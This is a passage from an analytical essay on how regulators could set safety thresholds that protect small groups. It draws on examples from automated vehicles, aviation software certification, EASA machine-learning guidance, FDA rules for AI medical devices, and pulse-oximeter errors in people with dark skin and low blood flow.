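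On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for carmakers to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In the agency's preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Safety campaigners quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) call the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The proposal is open for comment, and an industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

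Nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds already have some form of automatic braking, because 20 manufacturers voluntarily promised to install it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now kept that promise. But a system that works in some situations may still fail the federal tests.

Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer safety rating programme, also uses adult and child dummies and runs some tests in the dark. It awards points and converts them into stars, so a car can partly make up for a poor result in one scenario with good results in others. The rating is therefore closer to an overall limit than to a per-group limit.

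Test dummies usually wear a dark shirt and blue trousers. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, published tests in which an adult dummy crossed a dark road in various clothes, including a reflective jacket and clothing with reflective strips. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while a Subaru hit it only once. Some cars performed worse when the dummy wore reflective clothing, which people wear because it helps human drivers see them. If an automated vehicle had the same weakness, road workers could lose protection they have today, even if pedestrians as a whole became safer.

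IIHS also rates how well vehicles brake for pedestrians. Marginal and poor ratings were common among the cargo vans and work pickups that IIHS (2026) tested in October, but two electric vans earned good ratings. Like the Subaru's result, this suggests that the lower-rated vehicles perform worse than current technology allows.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

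The second aim is a positive risk balance. The first aim, to match a careful and competent driver, sets a higher standard than the average driver, because a careful and competent driver is not drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It may also protect some groups better than a standard based on the average driver would. A careful driver slows down near a school or for an elderly person crossing the road, so a vehicle that didn't would fall short even if its overall record was good.

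Neither aim prohibits making a group worse off. The Law Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not transfer risk to vulnerable groups. The safety principles could include such a rule, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on what they should contain.

The standard is hard to measure because crash records do not separate careful drivers from the rest. One option is to simulate a careful driver. In January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Such a simulation allows a comparison for a single crash, but the result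 depends on assumptions about when the simulated driver would have noticed the child.

### What fleet records show

Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. IIHS has also concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. These results satisfy the baseline rule for pedestrians as a whole, at least in the cities where the company operates. But the figures are not split by age, so they do not directly show whether children benefited as much as adults.

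A large enough fall in the total does set a limit on how badly any one group can fare. Suppose a group accounts for a share s of pedestrian injuries under human drivers, and the new total is k times the old one. Even if every remaining injury happened in this group, its injuries would be at most

k ÷ s

times what they were before. With a 92% reduction, k is 0.08. If children made up 20% of injured pedestrians, their injuries would fall to 40% of the previous level or lower. For wheelchair users with a share of 1%, injuries could in principle rise eightfold. The group can be worse off only if its share was below 8%. If the total fell by just 10%, however, every group with a share below 90% could be worse off. Large overall improvements therefore protect large groups without any special rule, but leave the safety of small groups open.

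This calculation assumes that the 92% is exact and that the two kinds of driver encounter the same mix of pedestrians. It also covers only injuries, although repeated near misses may be the only warning before the first death in a small group. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* counts such incidents as safety failures even when nobody gets hurt, and says companies should address these "risk hot-spots" as well as their overall record.

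### When nobody knows the baseline

To apply the baseline rule, a regulator needs to know how often human drivers injure members of each group under comparable conditions. Even the overall rate varies widely. Deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between American states, according to Koopman's slides, and Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A robotaxi that avoids snow and rural roads would compare well with a national average even if it drove no better than a person.

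Vehicle age also affects the comparison. The average American car is about 12 years old, and cars that old often lack automatic braking. Koopman and Widen describe a new car that is safer because of its emergency braking but more dangerous because of its automated driving. It could still have fewer crashes than the average car on the road. They call this a risk subsidy. A fairer baseline is a person driving the same new car, against which the automated driving would fail.

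Data on subgroups are even more limited. Police usually record the age of an injured pedestrian, but not skin tone or clothing, and nobody counts how often children cross in front of cars. Suppose children make up 10% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers in a city, but 20% of those injured by robotaxis. The robotaxis might be worse at detecting children, or they might drive past more schools. A regulator cannot tell which without knowing how many children each kind of driver encountered. Small groups also have fewer crashes, so a fleet would need to drive much further to show a difference for one group than for all road users together.

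When data are poor, a regulator that requires developers to prove that no group is worse off will block nearly every vehicle, while one that allows vehicles unless someone proves that a group is worse off will block almost none. Track tests can provide some of the missing data, because a regulator can test human drivers and automated vehicles with the same child dummy. But human drivers on a test track know that someone is watching them, so they probably drive more carefully than usual.

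### When the baseline is unfair

Even a known baseline may be unjust. In an experiment in Portland, Oregon (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), Black men at a crosswalk waited 32% longer than white men for drivers to stop. An automated vehicle that treated Black pedestrians as human drivers do would satisfy the baseline rule. The European Commission's report goes further than that rule and suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

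The rule can also block a change that would make risks more equal, because it protects every group's current position, including that of the group with the advantage. In the invented example, the existing system misses 3% of group M and 12% of group N. Suppose a new system missed 3.1% of M and 1% of N. It would miss 455 fewer people in total, but the rule would exclude it because it would miss 95 more people in M.

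Under this rule, whichever of A and B reaches the market first shuts out the other. Both are better than the existing system for both groups, so either would pass the rule if it came first. Once A is in use, however, B fails because M's failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. If B comes first, A fails because N's rate would rise from 3% to 10.5%.

American medical device regulation shows how an unfair baseline can persist for years. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker can get FDA permission to sell a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the predicate works worse for one group, a new device with the same weakness can still be equivalent to it. Another maker can then use the new device as a predicate, and the weakness may pass from one generation to the next without anyone deciding that it is acceptable.

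For example, because the 2013 guidance for pulse oximeters limits only the overall error, a new oximeter could match its predicate and still read too high in people with dark skin. The FDA's proposed gap limits would address this because they do not depend on how an older device performed.

Small losses can also add up. No test is exact, so regulators usually accept a new device if it is worse than the old one by no more than a small margin. If the margin is half a percentage point and every generation uses all of it, a group's failure rate would rise by two points over four generations, even though each device passed. Comparing every new device with the same fixed reference would prevent this drift, but it would not correct a bias in the reference itself. To correct that, the regulator would need to limit each group's failure rate or require the worst-served group's rate to fall with each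 generation.

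## Evidence and disclosure instead of a fixed number

Under an evidence requirement, the regulator judges the developer's testing, reporting, design and monitoring as a whole, without comparing any group's failure rate with a fixed limit.

One argument for this approach is that a limit nobody can check gives false assurance. Suppose a regulator sets a per-group failure limit of 5% and a test includes only 40 members of a small group. A device that misses 10% of that group would still have a 22% chance of missing two or fewer of the 40, and so appearing to meet the limit. A hospital that sees the certificate may then stop looking for the problem.

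Acceptable risk also depends on how people use a system. One program might move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, while another decides which scans no radiologist will read. At the same failure rate, the second is far more dangerous because nobody looks at the scans it misses. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all its output, but should need it if people rely on the output unchecked.

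A fixed limit can also keep a useful system off the market. In the invented example, a 5% limit would exclude System A, even though A is better for both groups than the system it would replace. Once a system is below the limit, its developer has no regulatory reason to improve it further.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a long-standing rule that sets no target figure. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In symbols, the employer must adopt the measure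 unless

cost > d × benefit,

where d is a factor greater than 1. HSE has no fixed value for d, but its guidance cites factors used at a public inquiry in the 1980s into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for workers and 10 for high risks.

Suppose the developer of System A could prevent 100 misses by reducing the failure rate in group N from 10.5% to 8.5%. The benefit would be $35 million at $350,000 a miss, the value calculated earlier from shipping data. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to make the change unless it cost more than $105 million. Like a per-group limit based on costs, ALARP protects small groups less, although a higher factor for people at high risk partly makes up for this.

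In practice, HSE rarely expects such a calculation. It first asks whether the employer follows established good practice. This test may help small groups more than the formula does. If other makers routinely collect training data from a group, a maker who does not would have to explain why, however small the group is.

HSE combines ALARP with a ceiling on individual risk, so ALARP does not show that a regulator can do without any limits. European medical device law is stricter about cost. Makers must reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so they cannot refuse a measure merely because it is expensive.

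### Why aviation does not measure software failure rates

Aviation software is the best example of safety without a measured failure rate. Engineers can estimate how quickly parts wear out, but software fails because of programming errors, which are present in every copy and cause the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise. Testing cannot show that such circumstances are rare enough. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that software meets the target of one failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure.

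Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European experts wrote together. Its development assurance levels set how rigorously a manufacturer must work, based on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Worst effect | Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition in a decision, showing that it can change the result by itself |
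| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | Every high-level requirement, but no set share of the code |

Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test whether it does. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of the work.

This process can miss dangerous requirements, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight control software worked as specified, but it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Requirements could similarly leave out a subgroup. If nobody writes a requirement that a pedestrian detector must work for children, engineers can meet every objective without testing it on a child.

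The argument that a numerical limit can't be verified is also much weaker for most medical devices than for aircraft software. No test can verify a failure rate of one in a billion, but a test with a few hundred members of the group would reveal a rate of 10%.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

Traditional development methods provide little evidence about a neural network, even when engineers follow them rigorously. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the network. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because every input uses every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

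EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs at a specified level on inputs it has not seen. To turn this into rules, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation.

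The developer first has to define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system should work, such as ranges of speed, altitude and visibility. It must then show that the training and test data represent those conditions and are independent of each other. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, which quotes EASA on the proposal, adds that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records that investigators can trace. A certified system could not keep learning in operation. To update it, the developer would have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

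In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of formal rules, for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where there may be no human present during the operation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay, reports that EASA accepts in this issue that nobody can check every behaviour of such systems, and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". According to the essay, EASA would also allow an assurance level one step lower for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be most catastrophic.

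EASA partly makes up for the missing failure limit by restricting which functions may use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, the levels for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. This works in aviation because manufacturers can keep using conventional software for the most dangerous functions. The same restriction would suit cancer detection poorly, because a miss can be fatal and machine learning may be the best method available.

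### When is a dataset representative?

EASA does not say how closely test data must match the operating domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to measure it. They compare the data with a target distribution, taken from real flights if possible and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or expert judgement. They rejected the chi-squared test, a standard statistical test that EASA suggests, as unsuitable for large datasets. With enough data, such a test can flag even trivial mismatches. One of the two measures they use instead is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

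D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of cases in category x and Q(x) is the share in the dataset. D is zero for a perfect match. As a rule of thumb, the researchers call a value below 0.05 "excellent" and a value of 0.5 or more a fail, and they stress that these are not regulatory limits.

They developed the measure for flight data, and it would be a poor safeguard for small groups of people. Suppose group N makes up 5% of the population but only 1% of the test data. Then

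D = 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.041,

which counts as excellent, although the test has only a fifth of the members of N that it should have. If N were missing altogether, D would be infinite. To avoid this, Stefani and colleagues give empty categories a share of one in a million, which brings D down to about 0.49, still just short of a fail.

Even a perfectly representative test may include too few people from N to measure that group's failure rate well. Testers would then have to oversample N and reweight the results to calculate the overall rate.

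EASA also wants evidence that the operating domain contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each. This comes closer to testing every group, but the number of cells grows so quickly that ten conditions with ten ranges each produce ten billion cells.

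### Bias in European and American aviation rules

EASA treats bias mainly as a matter of ethics. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which Waller presented for the agency in 2025, includes rulemaking text that requires developers to ensure that the system avoids creating or reinforcing "unfair bias", in both the data and the trained model. The text does not specify how to measure bias or set a limit on it. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, another set of Waller's slides for the agency, connects the ethics assessment to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination.

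The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* leaves ethics out but reaches a stronger requirement on safety grounds. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health but works better for some ethnicities than for others. The FAA counts this as a safety problem, and the designer must show that the system performs its function "across the entire community of pilots". This resembles a per-group limit, because a good average would not justify poor monitoring of a minority of pilots, but the FAA does not say how well the system must work for each group.

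EASA writes general guidance first, whereas the FAA applies existing rules and settles new questions project by project. Collins Aerospace, for example, used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose this function because a failure would have only minor effects, and then agreed with the FAA on what evidence to provide about the operating domain, the training data and the test results.

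American and European experts are also writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324. It was due in mid-2026, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December. The first version covers only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished model. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the model meets them. This approach again relies on measured performance, with figures chosen for each project. But expected error is an average, so the maker of the pilot-health monitor would still have to calculate it separately for each group.

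### Duties for AI medical devices

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design to use. The FDA recommends that makers describe the people in their data and report performance, with confidence intervals, in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity. It also suggests that they disclose known limitations in the labelling, possibly in a short summary called a model card, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The draft sets no maximum failure rate for any subgroup and no maximum gap between subgroups, whereas the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters, published the same week, includes gap limits.

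The difference makes some sense because all pulse oximeters measure the same quantity, while AI-enabled devices range from programs that sharpen images to programs that look for strokes. No single failure limit could suit all AI-enabled devices, but that doesn't rule out a limit for each type.

The FDA seems not to have finalized the draft yet, since Taylor reported in October 2026 that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the coming fiscal year. Like the oximeter guidance, the final version would not be binding, but an FDA reviewer can still ask a maker for missing subgroup results before clearing a device.

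In the European Union, the AI Act makes similar duties binding. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data, with statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system is intended to be used. Makers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they need it to detect and correct bias. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups when appropriate.

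The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave most of the decision to makers, the bodies that assess them and the writers of technical standards. The duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

### What makers have reported

A disclosure rule depends on makers reporting whom they tested their systems on, and the public documents for most AI-enabled medical devices omit basic details about those people. Muralidharan and colleagues, in a 2024 review in npj Digital Medicine, read the documents for 692 such devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6%, or about 25 devices, had documents reporting the race or ethnicity of the people tested. Age was missing for 81.6%, and fewer than half had detailed results from their performance studies.

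The FDA authorised all the devices before publishing the 2025 draft, so these figures do not show that the draft has failed. The public documents are only summaries, and makers may have given the FDA more detail in confidence. But a hospital deciding what to buy cannot use results that only the FDA sees. Race may not matter for every device, but age is relevant to almost any medical test, so it is hard to excuse leaving it out so often.

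Reporting who took part is not enough if the groups are too small to compare. In a 2026 scoping review, researchers judged 67% of the reported datasets to be at risk of being underpowered for analysis by sex, meaning they might well miss a real difference between men and women. Sex should be one of the easiest traits to study, since men and women each make up about half of the population. Datasets too small for this comparison would usually be even less adequate for studying an ethnic minority.

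European makers have not been much more open. In 2024, Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology, and the median product provided only 29% of the information they looked for. Warnings about using a product on different demographic groups were scarce.

This record counts against voluntary disclosure more than against evidence requirements in general. A regulator could refuse to consider applications that lack subgroup results, or require makers to publish those results, without setting a limit on the failure rate. It would need to specify which groups to report and how precise the estimates must be. Otherwise, a maker could comply by reporting a result from a few patients.

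### Labels and monitoring after sale

Good labels would let each buyer decide according to the patients it serves. In the invented example, System A misses 0.5% of group M and 10.5% of group N, while B misses 2.5% and 3%. If a clinic's share of patients from N is s, the two systems miss equally many people when

0.5 × (1 − s) + 10.5 × s = 2.5 × (1 − s) + 3 × s,

which gives s ≈ 21%. A clinic with a larger share would miss fewer people with B, and a clinic with a smaller share would miss fewer with A. A national limit that allowed only one of the systems would force some clinics to use the worse one for their patients.

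But a label only helps people who can act on it. A patient from N who goes to a clinic with few other patients from N would still get System A, with its 10.5% failure rate. Pedestrians do not choose which cars drive past them. Disclosure protects these people only if someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a court, acts on it.

Monitoring can cover many more people than a test before sale. The test may include only 100 people from N, but if the 100,000 cases in the example arise over a year, 5,000 of them will come from N. Suppose the maker of System A had wrongly reported a failure rate of 3% in that group. In the first month, staff would expect about 12 misses in N, but there would be about 44. If every miss were discovered, the mistake in the reported rate would be obvious within weeks.

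Most misses are harder to discover, because nobody investigates a patient whom the device has classified as healthy. If staff learned only of the one in twenty misses that led to a death, they would see about two a month in N instead of the expected 0.6. It could take many months to distinguish this from chance, while people in N kept dying at a rate of about 26 a year.

The usual reporting system is a weak substitute for checking a sample of cases. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database of reported device problems and found fewer than 1,000 reports for about 820 AI-enabled devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of devices. Such reports are also of little use for comparing groups unless hospitals record which groups their patients belong to.

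Monitoring also requires someone to decide when to act. If the failure rate in N turns out to be 10.5% instead of 3%, the maker could correct the label, retrain the model or withdraw the device. The "hard stop" thresholds that Liu and colleagues describe for hospitals determine in advance when to act, but they are fixed limits on performance. A regulator that sets no limit before sale may therefore still have to set one afterwards or leave the decision to the maker, who has a financial interest in keeping the device on the market.

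## Which groups a threshold must cover

Gap limits, per-group limits and the baseline rule all compare groups, and an evidence requirement usually includes results by group. Under every rule except an overall limit, a system can pass when a regulator groups people one way and fail when the regulator groups them another way.

Suppose a maker tests an oximeter on 100,000 people with low oxygen and counts how many it misses.

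| | Normal blood flow | Low blood flow | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 670 of 67,000 (1%) | 260 of 13,000 (2%) | 930 of 80,000 (1.2%) |
| Dark skin | 360 of 18,000 (2%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 760 of 20,000 (3.8%) |
| Everyone | 1,030 of 85,000 (1.2%) | 660 of 15,000 (4.4%) | 1,690 of 100,000 (1.7%) |

With a per-group limit of 5%, the device passes if the regulator groups people by skin alone or by blood flow alone. It fails if the regulator combines the two, because it misses 20% of people with both dark skin and low blood flow. A gap limit of 3.5 points gives the same results. So does the baseline rule if the existing device misses 5% of people in each of the four combined groups. The new device would be better for people with dark skin overall and for people with low blood flow overall, but it would miss four times as many of the 2,000 people with both.

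A regulator has to define the groups by something other than the system's results. If a threshold applied to every conceivable group, only a perfect system could pass, because the people the system fails would themselves be a group with a failure rate of 100%.

### Race or the cause of the error

Most research on oximeters has grouped patients by race or ethnicity rather than skin tone. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* pooled 23 oximetry studies, of which 19 classified patients by race, ethnicity or both, and only four by skin tone. Oximeters shine light through the skin, so skin tone can affect their readings, and race is an imprecise proxy for it. In *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, slides on the EquiOx study, Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues report that patients' skin tone varied widely within each self-reported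 race.

Grouping by race can make a failure linked to skin pigmentation look smaller. Suppose a device misses 20% of people with dark skin and 4% of everyone else, and that 60% of Black patients and 5% of other patients have skin that dark. The device would miss 13.6% of Black patients and 4.8% of other patients. It would meet a 15% limit for each racial group despite missing 20% of people with dark skin.

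In medical imaging, too, other characteristics can predict errors better than race does. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that classifies small areas of mammograms. Misses were more likely in areas with architectural distortion, a disturbance of the breast tissue's normal pattern, even after the researchers accounted for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with misses.

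Adjusting for image features such as architectural distortion helps an engineer find the fault, but it can mislead a regulator. If the model missed more cancers when distortion was present, and distortion were more common in one ethnic group, the model would miss more cancers in that group even if the adjusted difference was zero. Social categories are also practical because hospitals often record them, discrimination law protects them, and a regulator can use them before anyone knows the cause of an error. A regulator who knows the likely cause should set the limit by that cause and still check the results by race, in case the explanation is incomplete.

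### What skin-tone measures miss

Grouping by pigmentation requires a way to measure it. For decades researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The chart in the FDA's draft is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk designed to cover a wider range, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote, says that ten shades give more detail than the Fitzpatrick scale without overburdening raters.

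The Monk scale's weakness is that it depends on the rater's judgment. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* found good agreement between two raters who saw patients in person, with a score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* found only moderate agreement between annotators, who also tended to choose lighter shades than patients chose for themselves. Schumann and colleagues found that ratings were usually close to Monk's own but varied by region. For a few photographs, photographers in India tended to choose shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose shades 5 to 7.

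A person's race can also affect the rating. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared ratings with measurements from a colorimeter, an instrument that shines a standard light on the skin and records its colour. Raters of all races judged white people in photographs to be about two shades lighter than Black people with the same measured skin lightness. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the photographs showed only eight people and the researchers were proposing their own scale. Still, an error of two shades could put a volunteer in the wrong one of the FDA draft's three groups.

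The individual typology angle avoids the rater by using the instrument's measurements directly:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*), in degrees,

where L* is lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and b* runs from blue to yellow. Skin with L* of 65 and b* of 15 has an angle of 45°. If L* is 35 instead, the angle is −45°. Repeated measurements with one instrument agree almost perfectly, but Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured 52 people and found discrepancies between devices. Calculating the angle from an ordinary photograph is less reliable still, because the result changes with the lighting.

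As Cook and colleagues point out, the angle also ignores a*, the scale from green to red, and nobody has given a theoretical reason for the fixed value of 50. Two people can have the same angle even if one has much redder skin. They can even differ in lightness, since an L* of 60 with a b* of 10 also gives 45°. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) recommends measuring hue, from red to yellow, alongside lightness, and reports that this revealed biases in image datasets and computer vision models that measuring lightness alone had missed.

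The Monk scale and the typology angle describe visible colour, whereas half of an oximeter's measurement uses infrared light. Both measures are useful approximations of how skin affects the device, but the skin of two people with the same score may affect it differently.

### Dark skin combined with low blood flow

The invented oximeter example at the start of this section resembles a real result. Gudelunas and colleagues (2024), in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, lowered the blood oxygen of 146 healthy volunteers in a laboratory and compared 9,763 readings from two hospital oximeters with blood samples. They also recorded the perfusion index, which is the pulsing part of the infrared signal as a percentage of the steady part. They counted a value below 1% as low blood flow, which gives the device only a faint pulse to measure.

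A miss here means that the oximeter read 92% to 96% when the true saturation was below 88%. When blood flow was low, misses occurred in 1.1% of cases in light skin, 8.2% in medium skin and 21.1% in dark skin. Only low blood flow was associated with readings that were too high in light skin, while in medium and dark skin the error grew both as blood flow fell and as oxygen fell. A test that looked only at pigmentation, in volunteers with warm hands, could fail to detect most of these errors.

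The miss rate also depended on the device. Hendrickson and colleagues report miss rates of 30% for the Masimo oximeter and 8% for the Nellcor in people with dark skin and low blood flow.

Masimo disputes that its current devices have this problem. Sharma, Barker and colleagues, all company employees, objected in *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry* (2024) that the laboratory had used discontinued models and had placed Masimo's sensor on the ear as well as the finger. They reanalysed an earlier company study of 75 volunteers and found no missed hypoxaemia when blood flow was low. In those conditions, readings averaged 0.2 points too high in Black volunteers and 0.9 points too high in white volunteers.

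This is weak evidence that the problem is gone. Only 12 Black volunteers had readings with both low blood flow and saturation below 90%, and they were healthy people whom the researchers had kept warm. Both studies could be right if newer sensors are better, but a regulator would then need to test each sensor model in people with both dark skin and low blood flow. None of the three tests in the FDA's draft covers this group separately. Such patients are not rare in hospitals, since Hendrickson and colleagues report a low perfusion index in most of their observations of critically ill patients.

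### Failures in groups that nobody labelled

Testers can test combinations of skin tone and blood flow because they know to record both. Hidden stratification is harder to address because the failures concentrate in a subtype that nobody has labelled. For example, a dataset may label an X-ray only as "fracture", although some fractures are obvious and others are barely visible.

Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro re-examined a hip fracture model they had helped develop. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled 643 fractures by subtlety and location. The model missed 1.9% of all the fractures, but 9% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and about 10% of the subtle ones, which are the ones doctors most need help with. The numbers are small (the 10% represents about four of 38 fractures), but both differences were statistically significant.

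The make-up of a test set can hide such a failure, as it did for the collapsed-lung program that had learned to recognise chest drains. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the good overall score mostly reflected the program's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on those with untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro describe three ways to find such subtypes. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they will miss any they do not think of. A radiologist can look for patterns among the model's errors, which revealed the problem with chest drains, but may not notice a rare subtype. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their failure rates. Clustering worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared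 with 84% in a cluster with few. It barely separated the subtypes on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

### Searching for badly served groups

Newer search methods find much larger differences in failure rates than the usual comparisons by age, sex or race. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its failure rate ranged from 40% to 61% across groups defined by recorded traits, but from 2% to 90% across 15 groups found by software. Men with a high body mass index were overrepresented in the group with the 90% rate, yet the rate was only 52% among all men and 53% among severely obese patients.

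Part of this spread arises because the software sorted images partly by the model's own scores, and a cluster of images with low scores will contain many misses. In the group with a failure rate of 2%, the model labeled almost every heart as enlarged, including nearly all the healthy ones. The groups also changed when Bissoto and colleagues replaced the general image model used for sorting with a medical one, which produced groups linked to lung disease and old age instead.

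Searches can also miss real groups. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models to fail on certain kinds of photograph, such as elephants with people, then ran four search methods. The best found 48% of these planted weaknesses and the worst 9%. All four did worse on narrower groups, which ordinary tests are most likely to miss. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), methods that search a model's internal features may also miss failures because training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images. The features may then no longer contain the difference that caused the failure.

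The opposite risk is singling out a group whose high failure rate is only noise. Suppose a system's true miss rate is 2% for every group, and an auditor examines 200 groups of 50 people. By chance alone, three or four of the groups would show a failure rate of 8% or more. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, calls choosing which groups to test after seeing the results "hypothesizing after the results are known". Some search methods make this worse because they look for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is correct on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If the search returns only the other 10%, the model seems to fail on all such photographs.

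People who inspect the results can also be misled. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 participants looked at groups of images from such searches and guessed what the model was bad at. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on other images that fitted it, and participants described the same group differently.

A search can therefore identify groups to investigate, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a system. The auditor should describe the suspected group in words, collect new cases that fit the description, and measure the failure rate among them. Some groups cannot be described, such as one that Bissoto and colleagues found with a failure rate of 78% and no distinctive trait in the records. A label could not warn hospitals about such patients, but the software could still pass their images to a radiologist.

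### How fine the groups should be

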